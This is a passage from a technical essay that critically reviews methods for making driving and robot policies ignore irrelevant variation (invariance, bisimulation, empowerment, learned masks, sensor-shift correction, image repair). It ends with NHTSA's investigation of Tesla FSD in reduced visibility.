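Training increases the first term. Once z_s predicts the label, training does not reward the use of other evidence, even evidence that would be needed in new conditions. Jacobsen and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and added to each a single pixel whose position identified the digit. A standard network made no errors in training, but it had learned to ignore the digit itself and misclassified 74% of the digits once the pixel was removed.

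Training for robustness can make this worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines classifiers that must keep their answer under any change up to a size ε. For each image, the smallest change that alters the true answer has size ε*. If ε exceeds ε*, the classifier must ignore a change that matters. If ε is smaller than ε*, the classifier may still react to changes larger than ε that don't matter. No choice of ε avoids both errors unless the measure of size ranks every harmless change below every meaningful one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

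They demonstrated this on a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter the classifier's correct answer. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of the edited digits. The guarantee was sound, but it required the classifier to keep its original answer even when an edit had made that answer wrong.

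In driving, the changes that alter the fewest pixels can be the most important. Suppose a pedestrian 90 metres away fills about 100 of a camera's two million pixels. Rain alters thousands of pixels, so a limit on altered pixels that is high enough to allow rain would also allow the pedestrian to disappear. Naming rain as the factor to ignore avoids this error, provided that the software that adds the rain leaves the pedestrian visible.

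Tramèr and colleagues found some support for naming the factors a model should ignore. They added small rotations and shifts, which don't change a digit's identity, to robust training, and the classifiers then agreed with people more often on the edited digits. These classifiers still did worse than one with no robustness training.

A sensitivity term addresses excessive invariance more directly, because it penalises the policy for failing to respond to a change that matters, but it covers only the changes that designers include. PAIR-VLA moves the target, so L_sens would not stop the policy from learning to ignore an obstacle. The evidence that the term works is also thin. Adding L_sens to L_inv raised success by about seven points with new textures and with new lighting, but by only 1.5 points with new target positions, where a policy that ignored too much should have benefited most.

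Because L_sens rewards a change in either direction, designers could use a one-sided penalty for speed instead:

max( 0, v(g(o)) − v(o) · √(μ_wet / μ_dry) )

Here v is the speed the policy chooses. Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.7 when a road is dry and 0.4 when it is wet. A policy that chooses 25 m/s on the dry road then incurs a penalty if it chooses more than about 19 m/s on the same road when wet. Computing the penalty requires a reliable estimate of the friction, but not a recorded speed for the wet frame.

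### Choosing which conditions to train on

Engineers can't train on every combination of conditions, so they must choose which recordings to collect. Mallak and Maalouf studied this choice in February 2026 with VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recorded drives. They trained policies on one combination of their five environmental factors, then tested them with one, two or three of the factors changed. Each test run lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or about seven seconds.

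The table compares three versions of the same network, each trained on five recorded daytime drives in the countryside, with cars as the other traffic.

| Training conditions | One factor changed | Two changed | Three changed | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
| Spring, dry | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 45.4% |
| Winter, snow | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |

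Mallak and Maalouf conclude that winter training is the best preparation for single changes, while summer training gives the best overall average. But the winter policy's 97.95% on single changes may come from just one test condition. Another experiment in the paper lists 16 test conditions, and only one differs from the winter training set in a single factor, with animals in place of cars. Swapping the traffic was among the mildest changes in the study. If the winter policy was tested on the same list, its high score shows that it coped with animals on a snowy road, but not that training in snow prepares a car for nightfall or city streets. The overall averages of the winter and summer policies differ by only 1.5 points.

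In a further experiment, they trained on several sets of conditions at once, using a network that takes its image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language model. When they added a second set of recordings, showing the countryside at night, success in a city on a dry summer day rose from 60.6% to 70.1% without any city recordings. Success fell from 100% to 98.3% on the original training conditions and from 80.7% to 78.7% in a rainy city. With 100 runs per condition, the 9.5-point rise is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent, although using the same routes for both policies may make the comparison more precise.

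Adding dry daytime city recordings as a third set raised the success rate in the rainy city to 93.1%. This gain was larger than any from the night recordings, which suggests that engineers should record the difficult condition itself where they can. The number of recordings mattered less than the paper's summary implies. It reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of drives from five to 14, but the five were in spring and the 14 in summer. When all the drives were in summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

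Pretrained image features made a larger difference than any of these choices. With 14 summer drives, the network averaged 57.2% success in unfamiliar conditions without them and 88.5% with features from BLIP-2. But BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 59 metres. Features from CLIP, a smaller pretrained model, gave 86.4% and took about 67 milliseconds, roughly four times as long as the plain network.

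It is also hard to predict which recordings will help with a given condition. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that models did better in fog after training on real images of snow and rain than after training on real images of fog. A team with a limited budget therefore can't assume that each condition on its list needs its own recordings, or that recordings of one condition will improve driving only in that condition. It has to train on candidate sets of recordings and compare the resulting policies in conditions left out of training. For the rural road, that comparison should cover both the car's speed and whether it stays in its lane.

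## Inferring irrelevance instead of stating it

Before engineers can paint snow onto an image or mask out a tablecloth, someone has to name snow or tablecloths as irrelevant. Several methods instead have software infer what the agent should ignore. Recorded driving alone isn't enough to infer this, so these methods need another source of information, such as a comparison of several environments, a reward, or the agent's own influence on its surroundings. A person still has to supply that source, and a mistake in it can make the agent ignore something that matters.

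### What stays the same across environments

Invariant causal imitation learning, the method of Bica and colleagues, compares an expert's demonstrations from several environments. It keeps the variables whose link with the expert's action is the same everywhere. In symbols, an observation x in environment e is

x = q(s, ηᵉ)

where s contains the causes of the expert's action, ηᵉ contains everything else, and q is an unknown function that mixes the two and can be inverted. The software learns a representation of s that all environments share and a separate representation of ηᵉ for each environment, and trains the policy on s alone. It needs no reward and no further driving, so a company could apply it to recordings it already has.

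A person chooses the environments, which may differ only in things that don't cause the expert's action. The distribution of s, the expert's response to s, and the way s changes after a given action must be the same in every environment. The observations must also include every variable that affects the expert's action.

Changing weather, which Bica and colleagues use as an example, can make these conditions impossible to meet for any choice of s. Suppose an engineer uses dry recordings as one environment and wet recordings as the other, and careful drivers choose 25 m/s on the dry road and 19 m/s on the wet one. If s leaves out the wetness, the drivers respond differently to the same s. It also develops differently, because the same brake pressure slows the car less in the wet. If s includes the wetness, its values are not equally common in the two environments, because one is always wet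 and the other always dry.

The software would still return a policy. If it made the two environments look alike and each had the same number of recordings, a policy trained on squared error would learn to drive at the average speed, 22 m/s. With the illustrative friction coefficient of 0.4, the car would then need about 62 metres to brake to a stop on the wet road, instead of the 45 metres the slower drivers had allowed for.

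The method could work if the engineer divided the recordings by camera model and each camera had recorded the same mix of wet and dry days. Wetness could then be part of s, and the software could discard the differences between the cameras. But by sorting the files this way, the engineer would have decided that those differences are irrelevant and that wetness may matter. Bica and colleagues tested their method on control and healthcare tasks, so their results don't show how well it would work for driving if the files were sorted wrongly.

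### When ignoring an unstable cue is the safest choice

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, prove when a policy based only on stable information is the best choice. They consider an agent that makes a single decision. It observes some variables X, chooses an action, and receives a reward R that may also depend on hidden variables U. They judge a policy π by its average reward in the worst environment:

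V(π) = min over e of E[R | π, e]

A set of observed variables is invariant if, for a policy that uses only those variables, the reward to expect from given values of them is the same in every environment. The theorem states that the best policy based on an invariant set has the highest worst-case reward of all policies, under these assumptions:

- Environments may change the observed and hidden variables, but not the rule by which those variables and the action produce the reward.
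- Every combination of observed values is possible in every environment.
- At least one invariant set exists.
- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- For every environment there is another in which the observed variables look the same overall, but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden variables.

Finding an invariant set from recordings also requires assuming that links that are stable in the recorded environments are stable in all the others. The recorded drivers may have reacted to the unstable variables, so before comparing the recordings, the software has to resample the data to imitate a policy that ignores those variables.

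The last assumption in the list is doubtful for a wet road. Suppose a car can't measure the road's grip but can see whether the surface shines. Half the roads are slippery, and the car gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right speed and -1 for choosing the wrong one. The shine indicates the grip correctly 90% of the time in one region and 70% in another, which has different asphalt. A policy that relies on the shine gets an average reward of 0.8 in the first region and 0.4 in the second.

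Because the link differs between the regions, the search for invariant variables excludes the shine, and a policy without it earns 0 on average in both. The car would then ignore a cue that helps in both regions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since neither region makes the shine uninformative. If the company also planned to sell cars in a region where the shine was right only 20% of the time, a policy that relied on it would earn −0.6 there, and ignoring it would be safer. Whether the car should ignore the shine therefore depends on which regions someone includes in the set of environments.

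If the car had a sensor that measured grip, it might not need invariance. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if nothing relevant is hidden, ordinary training on all the recordings and all the variables gives the best worst-case policy. But the result also assumes that every combination of observations can occur, so it doesn't apply to a car whose wet recordings all come from slow traffic.

### What affects the reward

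A reward offers another way to decide what is relevant. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, build on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. The bisimulation metric turns this into a distance between states i and j:

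d(i, j) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + c · W(P(i, a), P(j, a)) ]

R(i, a) is the reward for action a in state i, and P(i, a) is the probability distribution over next states. The constant c, at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability moved between two states by the distance d between them, add up the results, and find the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Because W depends on d, d appears on both sides of the equation, and the rule includes the effects of all later steps.

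In one example, the two states are a dry road that stays dry and a wet road that stays wet. The car can keep its speed of 25 m/s or slow to 19 m/s. If the reward measures only progress, keeping speed earns 1 and slowing earns 0.76 on either road. Because the rewards match, the equation becomes d = c · d, so d is 0 and wetness is irrelevant under the metric.

Now suppose the designer subtracts 0.6 whenever the car is going too fast to stop within 45 metres. Keeping speed on the wet road then earns 0.4 instead of 1, and

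d = (1 − c) · 0.6 + c · d

which gives d = 0.6 for any c. The roads and the car are the same as before, and only the reward has changed.

The reward doesn't have to include grip explicitly, as long as grip affects something that it does include. Suppose the car can only keep its speed and earns 1 per step, but on the wet road it has a 1% chance per step of a crash, after which it earns nothing. The dry state is at a distance of 1 from the crashed state, so with c = 0.9

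d = 0.9 · (0.99 · d + 0.01 · 1)

and the two roads are about 0.083 apart. If the chance of a crash is one in a thousand, the distance falls to 0.009. Exact mathematics still separates the two roads, but a trained network could easily blur such a small difference, even though a crash is the outcome designers most want to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. They train it so that the distance between two encodings matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next encodings. They compare states under the actions the current policy takes, because the maximum over all actions is hard to compute for images. In the two-road example, a policy that always drove at 19 m/s would get the same reward on both roads, so training would not teach the encoder to distinguish them.

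They tested this on a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles, using five cameras on the car's roof. In each time step of 0.05 seconds, the car earned

progress in metres − 0.0001 × collision impulse − |steering|

| Method | Runs counted as successes (100 m) | Average distance | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning directly from images (SAC) | 12% | 123 m | 4,604 |
| DeepMDP, an earlier representation method | 17% | 107 m | 1,958 |
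| Bisimulation | 24% | 179 m | 2,673 |

The bisimulation policy drove furthest but had more intense crashes than DeepMDP. The reward may help explain the crashes, because the direct penalty for one is tiny. A 1.5-tonne car that hits a wall at 25 m/s and stops dead receives an impulse of 37,500 newton-seconds, which subtracts 3.75 points. The car gains that many points in 0.15 seconds of driving at the same speed, although a crash also loses it the progress it would have made afterwards.

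Zhang and colleagues report that their encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day. If rain in the simulator changes the image but not the tires' grip, ignoring it is correct there, but would be wrong on a real road, where rain reduces grip. They acknowledge a similar limit with a walking robot. A representation learned for walking will probably also work for running, but not for picking up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking.

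In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) confirmed this dependence using Zhang and colleagues' code. When they made the reward in a two-dimensional maze depend on only one coordinate, the representation became much less sensitive to the other. They also added irrelevant noise to the observations. The encoder mostly ignored the noise when it was random from step to step, but not when each value helped to predict the next. The network that predicts the next encoding had also learned to predict the noise, so states that differed only in noise appeared to have different futures. The exact metric would ignore such noise, but the learned version doesn't always. Drifting clouds and persistent rain are also predictable from one step to the next.

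Prediction without a reward is an even less reliable guide to what matters. In *The Right Future for Action*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three pretrained image encoders on 2,048 samples of robot manipulation. They measured how well a linear model could predict, from each encoding, how the encoding would change and what the robot would do. An encoder trained on geometry was the best of the three for predicting its own changes, with an R² of 0.404 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average), but the worst for predicting actions, with 0.270. One trained on video scored 0.152 for changes and 0.432 for actions. A driving agent that keeps whatever is easiest to predict could therefore retain information about the clouds and discard information about the brake lights ahead.

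### What affects the agent's control

Bastankhah and colleagues propose a method that needs no reward. It relies on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future:

max over p(z) of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Z is a choice among policies, p(z) is the probability of each, s₀ is the starting state and S⁺ is a later state. I is the mutual information, which is high if an observer could tell from the later state which policy the agent had followed. For example, a car that can reliably reach either of two places has an empowerment of at least one bit.

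They divide the state into three parts according to how each develops:

p(next state | state, action) = p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e)

The agent's action a influences y, such as the car's position. It doesn't influence w, which affects how y develops, or the noise e, which has no effect on y. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one way of maximising empowerment ignores e. If the policies and the representation also keep no more information than they need, and e can reach any of its values from any other, the representation ignores e too.

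The theorem doesn't let the agent ignore everything it can't influence, though it is commonly paraphrased that way. Black ice belongs to w, because the car can't remove it but slides further on it. An oncoming car belongs at least partly to y, because its driver may brake in response and a collision would move it. Even if it held its course whatever happened, it would still limit where the agent's car could go. The theorem therefore doesn't let the agent ignore either of them.

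It doesn't guarantee that the agent will heed them, though. Bastankhah and colleagues construct a case in which the representation misses a feature that affects control, and the same case can be described with an icy road. A car approaching a junction can brake early, brake late or not brake. Early braking always stops it before the junction, and not braking always takes it through. Late braking stops it half the time on a slightly icy road and 20% of the time on a very icy one. Early braking and not braking already produce the two outcomes as distinctly as possible, so the method gives late braking zero probability. Only late braking would reveal the difference between the two roads, so the representation treats them as the same, even though a driver who brakes late needs to know how icy the road is.

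They do prove that the representation captures everything relevant to control under two further conditions. The relevant dynamics must be deterministic, and for any two states there must be a starting state from which the agent can reach either in the same number of steps. Ice that changes over time can't meet both conditions. If it develops deterministically and the car can't influence it, a given starting state always leads to the same ice after a given number of steps, so the car can't reach both an icy road and a clear one in that number of steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any varying factor of type w, including black ice. The proofs also assume that the agent observes the whole state, but black ice is dangerous largely because it is hard to see.

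A red light at an empty junction is a clearer failure. The car can't change the light, and the light doesn't change how the car moves, so it belongs to e. The agent can drive through the junction equally well on red, and the method would discard the colour. A reward with a penalty for running red lights would make the colour relevant to bisimulation, but empowerment has no such term. (If cross traffic obeys the light, the light affects other cars and so indirectly affects where the agent can go. It then no longer belongs to e.)

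Bastankhah and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze, on a four-legged robot and in a kitchen, with noise added to the observations. The representation varied roughly a thousand times more with the real state than with the noise. These are good results for irrelevance of type e, but the noise had no effect on the task, so the tests don't cover traffic lights. Empowerment also gives the agent no reason to avoid accidents while it explores, because a crashed car is easy to distinguish from one that is still driving. Engineers would have to confine this kind of learning to a simulator that models ice realistically.

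### What a learned mask keeps

PAIR-VLA takes its mask of relevant objects from the simulator. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, instead learn a mask while training the policy on demonstrations. They first convert the observation into a list of n numbers, s, which ideally describes each object separately. An n × n matrix M, the mask, then multiplies the list, and the policy π sees only the result. Training minimises the ordinary imitation error over all recorded states s and actions a:

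sum of ½ ‖π(Ms) − a‖²

The weights in each row of M add up to one, so a larger weight for one variable leaves less for the others. If the list contains the position of a block and a noisier copy of it, training tends to move weight from the copy to the original, because the copy adds error without adding information. Once trained, M is the same for every image. Parekh and colleagues chose this because a mask that depended on the image could let irrelevant details back in.

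The TransMASK experiments used three simulated tasks (lifting a block, pushing a block and turning a Rubik's cube) with 100 to 150 demonstrations each. The inputs were the robot's own readings, boxes around the objects and features from a standard image network. Each method ran 100 times in the original scene and 100 times in a scene with a marble table, new lighting and altered blocks. TransMASK generally did best in both, and the trained mask gave most of its weight to the robot, the target and the object to be moved.

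In the altered scene, however, success fell by at least 45% for every method, and TransMASK kept only about half of its original performance. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the image features, which mix relevant and irrelevant information. The mask had reduced these features' weights, but not to zero. The paper puts TransMASK's advantage in altered scenes at at least 30% in the abstract but about 9% in the introduction. These may be relative and absolute gains, respectively, since a rise from 30% to 39% success would fit both.

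They then trained a real robot arm on 20 to 25 demonstrations per task and created an altered scene by covering the table with a white sheet. Each method ran 20 times per scene, with three random seeds. With the sheet in place, TransMASK did significantly better than ordinary imitation, but only slightly better than CLASS, a method that groups observations by the actions that follow them. CLASS had an advantage in this comparison because half of its demonstrations came from the altered scene, while all of TransMASK's came from the original.

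A person still provides the variables and the demonstrations, and for a car, both can lead to a wrong mask. The dashboard brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, and better than anything on the road ahead, so competition between variables should favour the light if it is on the list. Parekh and colleagues warn that irrelevant variables can also match the actions by chance in small datasets.

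A learned mask can also suppress information that the agent needs. In most recordings of a two-lane road, oncoming cars stay in their lane and the driver doesn't react to them. A mask trained on these recordings might give their positions almost no weight. When an oncoming car crosses the centre line, the fixed mask can't restore the information.

### Where the specification goes

The specification is probably easiest to check when the designer divides recordings into environments, because an engineer can go through the differences between two sets of recordings and ask whether each should affect driving. A reward is harder to review, because a penalty can look sensible until someone calculates that the penalty for a crash only cancels the reward for 0.15 seconds of progress. The designer also has to make sure that rare accidents occur in training. Empowerment removes the reward, but it leaves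 out traffic rules and other requirements that don't affect the car's movement, so someone has to add them afterwards. TransMASK spares the designer less of the specification than it appears to, because its mask works best on a list that already separates the objects, and making that list is much of the work of specifying what to ignore.

All four approaches also infer whether something matters to the agent as a whole, but the rural road requirement was only about steering. Wetness matters for choosing a speed, so a good representation has to keep it, and the policy can then use it for steering too. Designers who want the steering to stay the same in the rain still have to state that requirement and train for it.

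## Sensor changes to ignore, correct or report

Rain changes both the road and the camera image, but replacing the camera changes only the image. The right steering angle and speed therefore stay the same after a replacement, provided the car can still get the information it needs. Designers should decide whether the car ignores, corrects or reports a sensor change largely by how the change affects that information.

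| Sensor change | Effect on the information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | It survives, and the policy's output stays within its tolerance | Ignore |
| A moved or replaced camera | It survives in an altered form | Correct |
| Glare or dirt that hides the road | It is lost | Report |

Degradation detection handles reporting. It detects when a sensor no longer works well enough, then warns the driver, slows the car or hands over control.

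A camera that has moved may need correction even if its images look perfect. Suppose a workshop mounts a camera 1.53 metres above a flat road instead of 1.50, and the software judges distance by how far below the horizon a vehicle's wheels touch the road in the image. The software then places a vehicle 50 metres away at 49 metres, an error a designer might tolerate. But if the workshop also tilts the camera down by half a degree, and the software still assumes the horizon is at its old position in the image, it places the vehicle at about 69 metres. Once the new height and angle have been measured, the software can correct both errors.

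The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) similarly distinguishes correcting from reporting in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Wipers may clear rain, headlights may compensate for darkness, and a change of exposure may deal with light shining into the camera. NHTSA also asks Tesla which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it hand over control, and which it can't recognise. The table has no row for conditions that the car can't recognise, because the car can't respond to a condition it doesn't detect.

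### A growing drop of water

A fault that an agent should ignore at first can become one it should report. Suppose a drop of water on the lens blurs a round patch in the middle of the image, where the road ahead appears. In a two-megapixel camera with a 60-degree field of view, a vehicle 1.8 metres wide spans roughly 3,000/Z pixels at a distance of Z metres. A patch w pixels wide can therefore hide the vehicle until it is about 3,000/w metres away.

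On the wet road from the earlier visibility example, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 92 metres to stop.

| Width of the patch | Vehicle hidden until | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 300 m | Ignore the drop |
| 33 pixels | 91 m | The limit at 25 m/s |
| 60 pixels | 50 m | Slow to 65 km/h and use the wiper |
| 200 pixels | 15 m | Warn the driver and hand over, because the safe speed is about 33 km/h |

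A monitor should check whether the camera still shows as much of the road as the car needs to stop, rather than measure the share of the image covered. At the limit, the patch covers only 0.04% of the image, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also raise false alarms for harmless drops over the sky. The calculation is approximate, because a real drop bends light as well as blurring it, and a detector may need more than the edges of a vehicle.

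### Correcting for a known sensor

Engineers who know how a sensor errs can allow for its errors when they reuse old recordings. In *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, Etesami and Geiger (2020) describe a sensor by P(Y | X), the probability of each reading Y given the true state X. Engineers can measure these probabilities in tests or derive them from physics.

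Recordings of a human driver show P(a, y), how often the driver took action a while the old sensor read y. To copy the driver with a different sensor, engineers need P(a, x), how often the driver took that action in each true state x. This equation links the two:

P(a, y) = Σ P(y | x) · P(a, x), summed over the states x

Suppose an old camera recorded 1,000 moments. The vehicle ahead was near in 400 of them and far in 600. The camera reads "near" 80% of the time when the vehicle is near and 10% of the time when it is far.

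| | Camera reads "near" | Camera reads "far" |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 307 | 103 |
| Driver keeps speed | 73 | 517 |

A policy that copied this table would brake on 81% of "near" readings and 17% of "far" readings. But some of the driver's apparent mistakes are the camera's. If n is the number of times the driver braked for a near vehicle and f the number for a far one, then

307 = 0.8n + 0.1f

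103 = 0.2n + 0.9f

which gives n = 380 and f = 30. The driver therefore braked 95% of the time when the vehicle was near and 5% of the time when it was far. A car whose new camera always reads the state correctly can use those percentages directly.

Now suppose the new camera is right only 95% of the time, whether the vehicle is near or far. In similar traffic, the vehicle is actually near for 93% of the camera's "near" readings and 3% of its "far" readings. Etesami and Geiger propose averaging the logarithms of the driver's action probabilities over the possible states, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The car then brakes on about 93% of "near" readings and 6% of "far" ones. But copying the driver may not be the best policy when the reading is uncertain, since even a 3% chance of a near vehicle could justify slowing down. Their framework also covers estimating each action's effect,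 so that a designer can choose the action with the best expected outcome.

They also offer a shortcut that avoids solving the equations by averaging the recorded braking rates over the readings that the old camera tends to give in each state. Here it gives 68% for near vehicles and 23% for far ones, which is worse than copying the recordings directly. The shortcut is exact if the old camera's reading determines what the driver saw, so it suits a camera that alters the scene consistently but not one that often misreads it.

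The equations have a single solution only if the old sensor has enough distinct readings and those readings distinguish the states. If fog reduced the old camera's accuracy to 55% in both states, moving ten recordings from one column of the table to the other would change n by 100, compared with about 14 at the camera's original accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the readings are unrelated to the state, so no calculation can recover the driver's policy.

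Missing information can be more dangerous than noise. Etesami and Geiger describe drone recordings of motorway traffic that don't show indicator lights. When a vehicle signals, the driver behind slows down, and the vehicle then changes lane. Because the signal is missing from the recordings, the vehicle appears to change lane only when the driver behind slows down. An autonomous car that learned this pattern could accelerate, predicting that the vehicle ahead would stay in its lane, and crash.

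The researchers tested a version of the correction for linear relationships on drone recordings from German motorways, after distorting the data with a simulated sensor. Its results varied more between samples than those of the averaging method, but were better once there was enough data. In a separate simulation, the recordings lacked the indicator light and the equations left several policies possible, so the researchers had to specify part of the behaviour themselves by adding a rule that the car should not speed up when the light was on. The method is easier to apply to summaries, such as the distance to a vehicle, than to raw images, which would need an enormous table of probabilities.

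### Repairing images without a sensor model

Engineers can't measure P(Y | X) in advance for every mixture of blur, rain and darkness. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train a network called ACO-MoE to repair damaged images before the policy receives them. They add rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or compression to simulated scenes. At each step, the type of damage has an 80% chance of staying the same and otherwise switches.

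ACO-MoE contains several repair networks, and a router chooses one for each image. The chosen network outputs a repaired image ô and a mask m, which combine as

x̃ = m ⊙ ô + (1 − m) ⊙ b

As in PAIR-VLA, the mask keeps the foreground (the agent and the objects it needs), and b replaces the background, here with a constant. To produce the training masks, the vision-language model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed short descriptions such as "orange stick figure", and segmentation software outlined the matching objects. A language model helped determine what was relevant, as in the robot experiments with language-guided masks.

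The theoretical argument for this split assumes that the type of damage K is independent of the state of the scene S. The foreground F and the right action Y depend only on S, so

I(F; K | Y) = 0

which means that, for a given right action, the foreground reveals nothing about the damage. An ideal foreground also keeps all the information about the action except H(Y | F), the uncertainty that remains when the background is missing.

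The independence assumption holds in the benchmark because the software picks the damage regardless of the scene, but it often fails on a road. A lorry ahead throws up the spray that covers the lens, and blur increases with the car's speed. Spray is therefore evidence of a lorry, and a network that removes it may discard the only sign of a vehicle hidden from the camera. The mask can also delete background that matters, such as the sheen on wet asphalt.

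On eight simulated control tasks, damaged images cut one policy's average score from 769 to 562. ACO-MoE raised it to 730, recovering 81% of the loss. Recovery varied widely by task. ACO-MoE raised the score for a simulated running animal from 13 to 699, close to its clean score of 749, but for a finger that had to spin an object, it recovered only 6 of the 60 points lost. With six kinds of damage absent from training, ACO-MoE kept 70% to 97% of the clean score.

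Fang and colleagues also measured how much each kind of damage changed a policy's actions on a real robot arm. Even at full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed the error in the predicted joint positions by at most 8%, so a designer could probably let this policy ignore them. Motion blur raised the error by 15% at a fifth of full strength and by 134% at full strength. Repair removed 76% to 92% of the increase from blur.

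| Condition | Cube in box, without repair | With repair | Cup on coaster, without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Added motion blur | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

These large gains support image repair more than the split between foreground and background. The arm's policy had learned from full scenes, so the researchers turned the mask off and gave it complete repaired images. The results also show that simulated damage can differ greatly from real damage. Without repair, the arm succeeded in at least eight of ten trials under strong simulated low light but failed every trial in the dimmed room with added noise.

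ACO-MoE always returns a repaired image and has no way to indicate when too little of the scene is visible for a reliable repair. If a large drop hid a stopped vehicle, the network might fill the patch with empty road, and the policy would then receive an image without the vehicle. Fang and colleagues leave dirty lenses to future work. A car that used a repair network would need a separate monitor to check the original image.

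### Late warnings in Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began phasing out radar and sent its cars a software update with a degradation detection system. On 28 November 2023, a car using FSD was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved detection system the next day.

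NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* on CarComplaints.com. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002) of about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

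NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first inquiry, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led Tesla to report too few crashes.

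At 25 m/s, a driver who takes 3.5 seconds to react needs about 133 metres to stop on a dry road, so a useful warning has to come when the obstacle is at least that far away. If fog limits the camera's view to 100 metres, the car has to warn the driver about the fog itself while the road still appears empty, because waiting until it detects an obstacle or loses track of one would leave too little distance to stop.

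Tesla estimated that the improved detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. The update apparently would not have changed the other six. In a companion summary that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA says its concern covers the system both as originally deployed and as later updated. The agency didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

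On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. For each visibility condition and severity, the agency asked for the time from the condition's first appearance to its detection, from detection to the driver alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Other requests concern public claims, including Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". That statement could lead drivers to expect no warning.

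Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it more time for some answers. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as still under way. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the inquiry's 55 documents then public were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

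### Cameras alone or with radar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive with their eyes and that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Radar does produce false echoes, and cameras can read signs, lane markings and traffic lights. In April 2025, Tesla claimed that "direct photon-counting", a new way of using the cameras' data, eliminates the effect of glare. If true, this answers part of the case against cameras, but no processing can recover light that dirt has blocked.

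The comparison with human eyes is weak support for driving in fog, because people crash in fog too. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* notes that radar can still measure distance and relative speed when fog or glare spoils the camera image. Lidar also measures distance directly, although it loses range in heavy rain. Musk reportedly wrote in private that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. This account is second-hand, from the Chinese outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays the US site Electrek.

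NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public and, as Playtech cautions, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow case.

How much radar helps depends on how the car combines it with the cameras. Suppose that in glare each sensor misses 10% of stopped vehicles and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 clear stretches of road. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses 1% of the vehicles but brakes for nothing about twice per 1,000 clear stretches. If it brakes only when both detect something, it almost never brakes for nothing but misses 19% of the vehicles, more than it would with one sensor. A better rule would give the radar more weight when glare has blinded the camera. The car would have to detect the glare to do this, so it would still need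 degradation detection even with radar.

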